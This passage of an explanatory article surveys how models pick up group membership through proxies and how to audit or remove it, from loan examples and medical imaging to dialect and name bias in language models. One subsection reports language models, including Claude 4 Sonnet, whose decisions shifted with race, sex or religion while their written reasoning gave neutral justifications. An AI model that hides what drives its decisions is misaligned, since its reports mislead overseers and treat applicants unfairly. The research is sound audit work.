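Predictions can also reproduce a difference that exists only in the records. Suppose that 10% of applicants in each group really fail to repay, but the lender forgives late payments by members of A and records those by members of B as defaults. The records still show 20% for B and 10% for A. An accurate model would predict 10% for everyone, but the blinded model still predicts 16.3% in South and 11.0% in North. On average, it overstates risk by 5.2 points for B and 2.0 points for A. Blinding has reduced the bias against B, but the model now also overstates the risk of members of A, particularly those in South.

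The lender would not find this error by checking predictions against its records, because the predictions match South's recorded default rate of 16.3%. Ceccon and colleagues warn that bias in outcome labels is likely to go undetected when the training and test data share it. In their experiments, they therefore added bias to the training and validation data but left the test data unchanged.

The researchers used seven datasets, five tabular and two of medical images, and gave every model all the features except the protected attribute. In each dataset, they took members of the disadvantaged group with a favourable outcome, such as a high income or a good credit rating, and changed some or all of those outcomes to unfavourable. For the medical images, they counted the presence of a condition as the favourable outcome, because a missed diagnosis can deprive a patient of treatment.

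The table shows the equal opportunity gap, which is the share of favourable outcomes the model correctly predicted in the advantaged group minus the same share in the disadvantaged group. The last three columns differ in the share of the disadvantaged group's favourable outcomes that the researchers changed. The models are logistic regression for the tabular data and neural networks for the images.

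| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength (AUC) | Gap, none changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
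| COMPAS reoffending, race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables employment, race | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Biased labels did the most harm where proxies were strong. When all the favourable outcomes were changed, the four cases with an AUC above 0.9 had the four largest gaps. In COMPAS and Folktables, where the AUC was below 0.7, the gap did not change significantly.

A strong proxy alone need not produce a gap. Chest X-rays reveal a patient's sex almost perfectly, but the model's gap was only 0.01 before the researchers created a difference in the labels, because the original labels recorded conditions at similar rates in men (41%) and women (40%).

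Biased labels can do harm even when the gap is small. In Folktables, as the researchers changed more labels in the disadvantaged group, the model also recognised fewer favourable outcomes in the advantaged group. The pattern was similar in COMPAS and the German credit data. When a model cannot easily tell the groups apart, the bias affects people in both, as it affected the members of A in South.

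The datasets differ in more than proxy strength. In Folktables, the disadvantaged group is only 11% of the data, so even strong proxies would pass on less of the bias than they would if that group were larger. A better test removed features from the Adult and Folktables data one at a time, starting with the one most correlated with the protected attribute. As the proxies weakened, changing the labels widened the gap less. But each removal probably also took away some information about the outcome, so this test does not completely isolate proxy strength either.

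Ceccon and colleagues also tried leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data. When 20% of the group's favourable outcomes had been changed, this made the gap smaller in six of the eight cases, but the difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs only for marital status. Leaving the group out may help because, by the identity, a model trained only on A predicts E[Y | x, A] for everyone, so biased records of B are not blended into its predictions. The researchers warn against treating the result as a reason to neglect inclusion, and recommend using scarce data on disadvantaged groups first for evaluating models.

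### When a feature means different things

So far the group effect has been the same at every x, and blinding has lowered B's predicted risk. Blinding can instead raise B's predicted risk if a feature predicts default in one group but not in the other. Suppose 100 members of A and 150 members of B have a short credit history. In A, a short history usually follows earlier trouble with debt, and 30% of these applicants default. In B, it usually means the applicant's family saved and borrowed outside banks, and only 10% default. Everyone else in both groups also defaults at a rate of 10%.

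A blinded model sees 45 defaults among the 250 people with a short history and predicts 18% for all of them. With a cutoff of 15%, the lender makes these decisions:

| | Blinded model | Model with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Members of B approved | 150 of 300 (50%) | 300 of 300 (100%) |
| Members of A approved | 600 of 700 (86%) | 600 of 700 (86%) |
| Default rate among approved | 10% | 10% |

Without the label, the model rejects half of group B, although B's members are, on average, less likely to default than A's. The model with the label approves 150 more people at the same default rate, so it is better for the lender and for B.

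In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) report an empirical example from college admissions in which including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency. They argue that a preference for fairness should affect how a decision-maker uses predictions, for example by setting different cutoffs for different groups, but should not change the predictions themselves. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) extends the argument to biased training data.

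The argument could also hold for the lender with biased records. If the lender knows that its records overstate B's default rate by 10 points, it can subtract 10 points from predictions for B made with the label. It can't correct the blinded prediction for South in the same way, because it doesn't know which applicants the error affects. The correction also requires knowing the size of the bias, which the lender can't learn from the records alone.

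Blinding can also harm a protected group whose members have a lower risk than other people with the same features. Suppose that 30% of men and 20% of women with the same criminal record reoffend, and that 80% of the people with that record are men. A score that ignores sex gives everyone in this group a risk of 28%, which overstates the risk for women by 8 points and understates it for men by 2. A court that used the score to decide on release would hold some women it would otherwise have freed.

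An organisation that wants these gains usually has to treat people differently by group, which the law may forbid as disparate treatment. But according to *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the California Law Review, discarding group labels makes bias harder to detect and can make it worse.

A blinded model still depends on group membership even when it is required to produce equal results. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) studies predictions that must have the same distribution in both groups. It draws on earlier work showing that, when the label is unavailable, the most accurate such predictions still rely on the probability of each group given x. In the loan example, where area is the only feature, the lender could meet the requirement only by predicting the overall default rate of 13% for everyone. This would lose no useful information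 if area mattered only as a proxy, but it would discard real information about risk if people in South were more likely to default regardless of their group.

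## Text, images and language models, where there is no column to remove

In a table, an organisation can delete the column that holds the group label and then check the other columns for proxies. An X-ray or a letter has no such column. Information about the group can be spread across thousands of pixels or words, and deleting enough of them to hide it might also remove what the model needs for its task. People often can't see this information, so they don't know what to delete.

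### Race in medical scans

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, although radiologists generally assume that scans do not show it. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do this in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from datasets the networks had not trained on, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

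The researchers then checked whether the networks were only picking up some other difference between the groups, such as body size or illness. They tried to predict race from each of these alone:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
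| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

The networks did about as well on patients with no recorded disease, on images without the brightness that shows bone density, and on images from a single hospital or machine. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of these and other features could explain part of the result, but found no specific feature that did.

They could not find the information in any one part of the image either. The networks could usually identify race from a ninth of an X-ray almost as well as from the whole. They still performed well after a filter had removed all recognisable anatomy, and they beat chance on images of only 4 by 4 pixels. Cropping or blurring a scan would therefore make it useless for diagnosis well before it hid the patient's race.

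Heart ultrasound gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 99,909 videos from Stanford and tested it on patients at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles. It predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85 but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. A network trained at Cedars-Sinai on the same view of the heart scored 0.54 to 0.60 for race.

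Duffy and colleagues suspected that the networks were recognising age, sex or illness, whose distributions differ between racial groups. To test this, they varied the share of men among White and non-White patients in the training data. With equal shares, the AUC for race was 0.57. The AUC rose to about 0.84, the same as for recognising sex, as the data approached the extreme where every White patient was a man and every non-White patient was a woman.

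Gichoya and colleagues had considered the same kind of explanation for X-rays and rejected it. Both teams may be right, because they studied different kinds of images. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI scans, networks predicted race mainly from areas outside the heart, such as the fat under the skin, and from image artefacts. Accuracy stayed high when the researchers removed the heart from the images and fell when they cropped the images tightly around it. A heart ultrasound shows little besides the heart, which might be why it reveals less about race.

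A blinded model can use race by either route. If most White patients in a hospital's data are men, a model that recognises sex also has some information about race. But such a proxy depends on the hospital's mix of patients and can disappear elsewhere.

### Race in clinical notes

In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on nursing notes for about 58,000 Black and White patients at two hospitals. They first deleted words that state a patient's race, such as "African-American" and "Caucasian". Their best model predicted race from the remaining text with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. This is compatible with the small gains that Cheng and colleagues found in health records, because Cheng's team measured what coded data add to a name and address.

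Some of the clues were illnesses that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease and asthma. Others came from the way nurses wrote. Notes on White patients mentioned redness and bruising more often, possibly because nurses miss these signs on darker skin. Among married women in Boston, the word "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients. In New York, nurses used the word "demanding" about 1.2% of Black patients and 0.5% of White patients. When the researchers also deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC for Boston fell only to 0.73.

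Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the race of ten patients from one note per patient. The physicians were right 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. The researchers conclude that human reviewers probably would not notice if a model relied on race.

This comparison makes the physicians look worse than it should. The researchers had chosen four notes that a model classified correctly, four it got wrong and two it was unsure about, so the model would also have scored about 50% on them. The best-performing models also used all of a patient's notes.

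### Predicting the group and using it

These studies show that scans and notes reveal race (proxy capacity), but not that a diagnostic model relies on it (proxy use). *Reading Race* (2021), an earlier version of the study by Gichoya and colleagues, warns that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists looking at the same images could not tell.

Adam and colleagues used a simulation to show that a blinded model can use race in this way. They took the real notes of 2,014 Black and 2,014 White patients, gave half of the patients an imaginary condition at random, and invented treatment decisions that favoured White patients. They trained a model to reproduce those decisions from the notes, without any explicit mention of race. A 10-point gap in treatment rates led to a 3-point gap in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of almost 10 points. Because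 the condition was random, the model could reproduce the gap only by using what the notes revealed about race. It reproduced about a third of the bias, much the same share as was reproduced through the address in the loan example.

An auditor can't control the decisions in a real model's training data, but can still test whether the model uses group information. One way is to change only the cue, such as the name on a CV, and check whether the decision changes. This requires a cue that someone can identify and edit, and X-rays rarely have one.

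The other is to find the part of the model's internal calculations that differs between groups, neutralise it, and check whether the gap in decisions shrinks. Finding group information inside the model is not enough to show that it affects decisions. In the heart MRI study, a simple classifier could identify race from the internal representations of a model that outlines the heart. The researchers call this a likely cause of the model's unequal accuracy, but the model could also hold the information without using it.

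### Dialect in language models

Text is easier to edit than a scan, so most audits of language models swap cues. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted a technique from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a version in standard American English ("I be so happy" and "I am so happy", for instance), as well as unpaired tweets in both dialects. Without mentioning race, they gave the tweets to 12 models and measured how likely each was to continue with particular words about the writer.

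The models linked African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction for 68.7% of the tweets in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively. Yet when the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training on human feedback had improved what the models said about the group when it was named, but it had no clear effect on how they responded to the dialect.

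Those models are now obsolete, but two studies from 2026 found that the bias persisted in later ones. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models whose weights anyone can download, using prompts about choosing tenants, neighbours and roommates. Negative adjectives were on average about 17% more likely after a text in African American English than after the same content in standard English. They were also more likely after Nigerian Pidgin, but less likely after Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in formal settings.

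The effects were small. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect text with trivial information, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the probabilities of the adjectives shifted only modestly less. Some opposites also became more likely together, such as "loud" and "quiet" for a roommate after text in Nigerian Pidgin. The study measured word probabilities, and a shift in these may not change any decision.

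In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 to rate the paired tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models rated African American English worse, and the gap grew when both versions were presented together, as might happen when a model ranks job applicants. An audit that presents one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias.

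Naming the dialect in the prompt made the gap even larger. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models are more positive when the group is explicit. But both results can be true, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans in general, whereas here the models still had a text in the dialect to judge.

### Names in chat and in hiring

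A chatbot that stores a user's name has a cue to their sex and race in every conversation. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replayed the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations with different names. They used another language model to judge whether the difference between two replies reflected a harmful stereotype, such as suggesting nursing to Mary and medicine to John. Because replies also vary at random, they subtracted the rate at which the difference went against the stereotype, such as suggesting medicine to Mary and nursing to John.

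The net rate for gender was below 0.1% across all the models, and the researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies. The highest rate was just over 2%, when the oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote stories. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, made the bias roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the tasks they compared. The results for race are less certain because the judging model's ratings correlated less closely with people's ratings, at 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names, compared with 0.86 for gender.

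A model that shows little bias on a simple test may show more in realistic use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates, changing only the names and pronouns that signalled race and sex. With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the details for Meta, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B, and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

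All the gaps favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Asking the three commercial models to reason in writing before deciding eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs without names. They added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or one where most students are White (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college also signals prestige and location, so this result alone does not show that the models were responding to race.

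To settle this, the researchers intervened inside four open-weight models. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers ran each model on synthetic texts about people from two groups, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After rescaling, this gave a direction u along which the groups differ. They then adjusted every activation v as the model read a CV:

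v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v · u is the position of the activation v along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If one group averages 3 and the other 1, b is 2, and the formula moves every activation to 2 along u without changing its components in perpendicular directions.

The adjustment reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It also reduced the gap between colleges, even though the researchers had found the direction using other texts without such a college line. This is good evidence that the models had inferred race from the college and used it. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.5 points or less for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two. But the method requires access to the model's internals, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

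### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an organisation may not be able to detect discrimination by reading it. Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning in cases where the decisions were biased and found no mention of race or gender. These cases included 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex. The model gave neutral justifications for both decisions on each CV.

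*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this search and applied it to hiring, loan and university admission decisions made by seven models from 2025. A language model reads 30 sample applications, suggests cues that might matter, and writes two versions of each application that differ only in the cue. If the cue has no effect, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other. The researchers counted a bias as unmentioned if the imbalance was statistically significant and the reasoning cited the cue in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

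In hiring, five of the seven models had unmentioned biases in favour of women, and five had unmentioned biases in favour of Black-sounding names. The effects were mostly 3 to 5 percentage points, smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found on the same CVs. In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4's approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. Religion appeared in its explanations in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the applicant's debt was described as too high in one explanation and acceptable in the other.

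Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographics far more openly than the other models. It mentioned one cue to race in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions, it sometimes counted an applicant's background as a strength, while in loans it noted the background and called it irrelevant. Grok had few unmentioned biases, partly because the method excludes cues that a model often cites and partly because many effects were not significant. Grok's statement that a cue is irrelevant is no more reliable as evidence than another model's failure to mention the cue. Only swapping the cue can show whether it changes the decision.

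### What name swaps miss

Deleting names from applications leaves in colleges, clubs, neighbourhoods, languages and writing style, some of which affect decisions. In the loan tests by Arcuschin and colleagues, two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. A test that swaps only the names can't detect this effect, because the writing stays the same.

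Suppose that a language model reads letters from the 1,000 loan applicants and refuses everyone who mentions living in South. An auditor who swaps the names finds that no decision changes. Yet the 60-point gap in approval rates from the earlier example remains. If the auditor swaps the area instead, every decision changes, an effect of 100 points. The resulting gap between the groups depends on how common the cue is in each:

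gap from a cue = effect of the cue × difference between the groups in how common it is

For the area, the gap is 100 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 60 points. If 70% of A and 30% of B wrote formally, an effect of 4.4 points would add 4.4 × (0.70 − 0.30) ≈ 1.8 points to the gap. The formula assumes that a cue's effect is the same in both groups and does not depend on the other cues.

Different cues to the same group can also have opposite effects. In the hiring studies, models favoured Black-sounding names, but in the dialect studies, models treated African American English less favourably. The studies used different models and tasks, so subtracting one effect from the other would not give a valid net effect. An audit that swapped only names could report an advantage for Black applicants while missing a disadvantage for those who write in the dialect.

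Swapping the dialect as well would still miss differences in content. Hofmann and colleagues point out that people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different topics. Pairing texts with the same content in different dialects isolates the effect of dialect, but real applicants never submit such pairs. Unpaired texts are closer to real applications, but they mix the effects of dialect and topic. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their name swaps miss differences in what users write about and how they write.

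Auditors can only swap cues that they or their software identify, and the edits may change more than the auditors intend. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the cues their software proposed because the edited applications also differed in other ways. To measure the whole gap, including the part due to unidentified cues, an auditor has to compare the model's decisions on real applicants from each group. This comparison requires group labels, unlike a name swap.

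## Removing or weakening proxy features

If a model's features reveal the group, an organisation can delete some of them, change their values, or change how the model uses them to make predictions. Almost all of these methods require group labels while the organisation is building the model, even though they aim to keep group information out of the decisions.

### Dropping features

Dropping a feature guarantees only that the model cannot use that feature. In the loan example, dropping the address only narrows the gap in the blinded model's average predictions from 6.4 points to 5.1, because the phone plan and the shopping chain reveal much of the same information. Dropping the phone plan as well narrows it to 3.2 points. To be sure of closing the gap, the lender would have to keep dropping features until a classifier could predict the group no better than by guessing, as Ceccon and colleagues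 did in their experiments.

How much predictive performance a model loses when proxy features are removed depends on how much those features help predict the outcome. In Sharma's census example, where low education was a proxy for the category "some other race", removing education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887 for a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000.

### Repairing features

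An organisation can change the values of features until they no longer reveal the group, instead of deleting the features. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) develops a way to do this from the 80% rule, a US guideline for employers. Under this rule, a selection process has a disparate impact if one group's success rate is 80% or less of another's.

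They proved that a lender can break the rule only if its features predict the group well enough. Suppose a lender approves a share β of group B and breaks the rule, so that it approves at least β / 0.8 = 1.25β of group A. Anyone who sees its decisions can guess that approved applicants belong to A and refused applicants to B. This guess is wrong for β of group B and for at most 1 − 1.25β of group A. The average of the two error rates, called the balanced error rate, is therefore at most:

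(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

If no classifier can predict the group from the features with an error rate this low, no decision that uses only those features can break the rule at that approval rate. The standard is strict, since pure guessing has a balanced error rate of 0.5. For a lender that approves 20% of group B to meet it, every classifier using the lender's features would need a rate above 0.475, but the address alone is enough to predict the group with a rate of 0.20.

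The repair changes one numerical feature at a time, according to each person's rank within their own group. In an invented example from Feldman and colleagues, women's test scores average 550 and men's average 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 rank equally high in their groups, so the repair gives both 625, the midpoint. It keeps the order within each group but gives both groups the same distribution of scores.

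This requires knowing the group of every person whose score changes, including new applicants. It also treats people with the same score differently. A man with 500 gets 625, while a woman with 500, who is below the women's average, gets about 438. US law may not allow this. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employer discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the majority group. Feldman and colleagues accept that any repair must address this problem.

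Repairing each feature separately can also miss what the features reveal in combination. Suppose half of each group rents and half has a phone contract. In group A, only the renters have a contract, while in group B, only the non-renters do. Neither feature alone reveals anything about a person's group, so the repair changes neither, but together they identify everyone's group.

The loss of accuracy varied widely between datasets. Feldman and colleagues measured accuracy as 1 minus the balanced error rate for the outcome, so guessing scores 50%. In the Adult census data, a full repair for sex lowered the accuracy of income predictions from about 74% to 72%. In the German credit data, a full repair for age lowered accuracy from about 72% to 50%. An organisation can move the values only part of the way, which preserves more accuracy but leaves some of the difference between the groups.

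### Correcting one feature with the others

Sharma's feature adjuster does not need the group of new applicants. It adds a correction to a feature that has failed Sharma's proxy test:

adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

Sharma uses group labels to train a function, g, that adjusts a feature's values to lower the group's highest share in any region of the feature. A penalty on large corrections keeps the adjusted values close to the originals. After training, g needs only an applicant's features.

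The table compares versions of the education feature in the census data, where 11.7% of people belonged to the group. The last two columns compare each version with a model without the feature. A neural network produced the adjusted versions, with a weaker penalty on corrections for each successive version.

| Education feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
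| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Small correction | 0.240 | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Medium correction | 0.161 | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Large correction | 0.140 | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Random noise added | 0.195 | −0.0003 | None |

The adjuster did much better than random noise, which destroyed the feature's predictive value before it hid the group. But adjusting the feature instead of removing it could save at most about 0.01 of AUC here. In simulated data with a more predictive feature, removal lowered AUC by 0.042 to 0.051, and the adjusted versions avoided 68% to 90% of that loss.

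The adjustment does not reduce what all the features together reveal about group membership. The correction depends only on the other features, which the model also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. If the original value is 10 and the correction is 3, the model receives 13 along with the features that determine the 3. Part of the accuracy that the adjustment preserves may come from this recovery. Sharma presents the method as a remedy for single features, and says it is legally unsettled whether lenders may use group data this way.

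### Erasing the group from representations

Text and images may have no separate feature to drop or correct. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then makes its prediction from that list. Researchers have therefore tried to remove group information from the representation.

One method is adversarial training. Researchers train one classifier to perform the task from the representation, and a second, the adversary, to predict the group from it. At the same time, they train the encoder, the part of the network that produces the representation, to minimise:

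task loss − adversary's loss

A higher loss means worse predictions, so the encoder learns to make the first classifier more accurate and the second, the adversary, less accurate. If the adversary ends up no better than guessing, the encoder seems to have removed the group information.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes group information from a text encoder. They trained networks on at least 160,000 tweets to predict either the sentiment of a tweet or whether it mentioned another user, while an adversary was trained to predict the writer's group from the encoder's output. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, to predict the group. In one test, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time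 and the new classifier 56.0%.

| Task and group | Group accuracy, no adversary | Group accuracy, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some of the information about race but little of the information about gender or age. On tweets the network had never seen, the new classifier did even better at predicting race in the sentiment task, at 59.7%. A likely reason is that the encoder and the adversary change together during training, so the encoder learns to defeat that particular adversary, while the new classifier learns from a fixed representation. Elazar and Goldberg also tried larger adversaries, heavier weights and several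 adversaries at once, which helped but did not remove all the information. An organisation should therefore test the result with a new classifier, because the adversary's own score can be misleading.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that the average representation is the same in every group if and only if no linear classifier can predict the group with a lower loss than a constant guess. Its method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible. Karvonen and Marks similarly moved a language model's activations to the midpoint between two groups.

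Equal averages do not hide the group from nonlinear classifiers. Suppose one number in the representation is 0 for everyone in group A, 1 for half of group B, and −1 for the other half. The average is 0 in both groups, so a logistic regression, which is linear, gives everyone the same probability of belonging to B. But a classifier that checks whether the number is 0 identifies everyone's group correctly. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), nonlinear classifiers can still recover the sensitive attribute after LEACE and earlier linear methods.

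Linear erasure may also improve fairness less than it first appears to. The LEACE paper removed gender from representations of short biographies, predicted each person's profession, and compared the shares of women and men in each profession who were classified correctly. Across professions, the typical gap between these shares fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the profession classifier to the altered representations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement, and raised accuracy to 78.1%.

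*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that, in theory, a later linear classifier that chooses among several outcomes can leak a two-group attribute even if no linear classifier can predict that attribute from the representation. For a yes-or-no outcome, the researchers derived an upper limit on the leak.

There is also a conflict between hiding the group in the whole population and hiding it among people with the same outcome. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that when the outcome is related to the group, a representation cannot do both against linear classifiers and still carry a linear signal about the outcome. The loan example shows why. Suppose a score averages m₁ among people who default and m₀ among people who repay, regardless of group. With default rates of 20% in B and 10% in A, the average scores are:

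B: 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀
A: 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀

These are equal only if m₁ = m₀, in which case the average score no longer distinguishes people who default from people who repay.

A lender therefore has to choose between hiding the group overall and hiding it only among people with the same outcome. The first option loses accuracy or leaves a difference between members of A and B with the same outcome. The second makes the groups' average scores differ, because their default rates differ. He and colleagues adapted LEACE for the second option and tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the diagnosis and the presence of a chest tube as the attribute to hide. Their version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. They warn that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the method. On that data, a fitted linear classifier scores an AUC of 0.5 by construction, so that score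 is not evidence that the attribute is hidden in new patients.

Newer methods try to remove nonlinear links as well. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the group after earlier nonlinear methods had been applied. Its method removes the information in small steps, which shows how much task accuracy is lost at each step. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to move group information into a part of the representation that the final classifier does not receive.

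The LEACE paper conjectures that no practical method can hide the group from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the representation, unless its designers know in detail how the data were generated. In practice, researchers test nonlinear methods against particular classifiers, and a stronger classifier may still recover the group.

### Averaging over the groups

An organisation can also leave the features alone and change how it calculates the prediction. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, and Lindholm and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing*, first fit a model that includes the group label. They then average its predictions over the groups, with the same weights for everyone:

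prediction for x = Σ_d E[Y | x, d] · P(d)

A blinded model also averages over the groups, but it weights them by P(d | x), the probability of each group given the person's features. If the weights are instead each group's share of the whole population, a person's features no longer serve as evidence of their group. In the original loan example, where 20% of B and 10% of A default in both areas, the prediction becomes 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13% in both South and North. The blinded model predicted 16.3% in South and 11.0% in North.

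Averaging does not remove differences that come from the features themselves. Suppose living in South adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of default. Then 25% of B and 15% of A default there, while the rates in North stay at 20% and 10%.

| Model | South | North | Average for B | Average for A | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 21.3% | 11.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% | 6.2 |
| Averaged | 18.0% | 13.0% | 17.0% | 14.0% | 3.0 |

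The remaining gap is 3 points because 80% of B and 20% of A live in South, and 5 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 3. If the lender refuses all applicants with a predicted risk above 15%, it still refuses everyone in South, so the gap in approval rates stays at 60 points.

If B's higher default rate exists only in the lender's records, averaging spreads the error evenly. In the earlier example of biased records, averaging overstates everyone's risk by 3 points, while the blinded model overstates it by 5.2 points for B and 2.0 for A.

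The method reduces accuracy because it is designed to ignore what the features reveal about group risk. In the original example, it predicts 13% in South, where 16.3% of people default. It can also do more harm than blinding when a feature means different things in different groups. For applicants with a short credit history in the earlier example, averaging gives 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% = 24%. The true rate for B is 10%, so this prediction is further off than the blinded model's 18%.

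To fit the model, the organisation needs labels and enough people from each group with similar features. The Adult data, for example, contain almost no women with the value "husband".

### Rewarding people for resembling a group

Lipton and colleagues object to methods that use the group label in training to equalise outcomes but withhold it from the finished model. Such a model can favour members of a disadvantaged group only indirectly, by favouring anyone with similar features.

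They demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated job applicants. The women had about 5 years of experience on average and the men about 11, and the employer had hired on experience alone. An existing method of this kind nearly equalised the hiring rates by giving weight to hair length, which had no bearing on past hiring. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men who previously would have had too little experience to be hired.

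Lipton and colleagues found a milder version of this in data on about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. Men and women had similar admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing 25% of the women's admissions to rejections. The other features predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. The same method newly rejected 43 applicants in the test data. Five of them were women, all with features more typical of the male applicants.

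*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method can reach parity by favouring applicants in subfields with more women, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning. This could give women a reason to avoid fields where they are already scarce.

Lipton and colleagues prefer to set a separate cutoff for each group, which keeps the order of candidates within each group. They prove that this is the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity if the organisation knows the true probabilities. In the admissions data, the training-only method raised women's admission rate from 71.4% to 77.6% of men's. Separate cutoffs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to nearly 100% with accuracy less than one percentage point lower.

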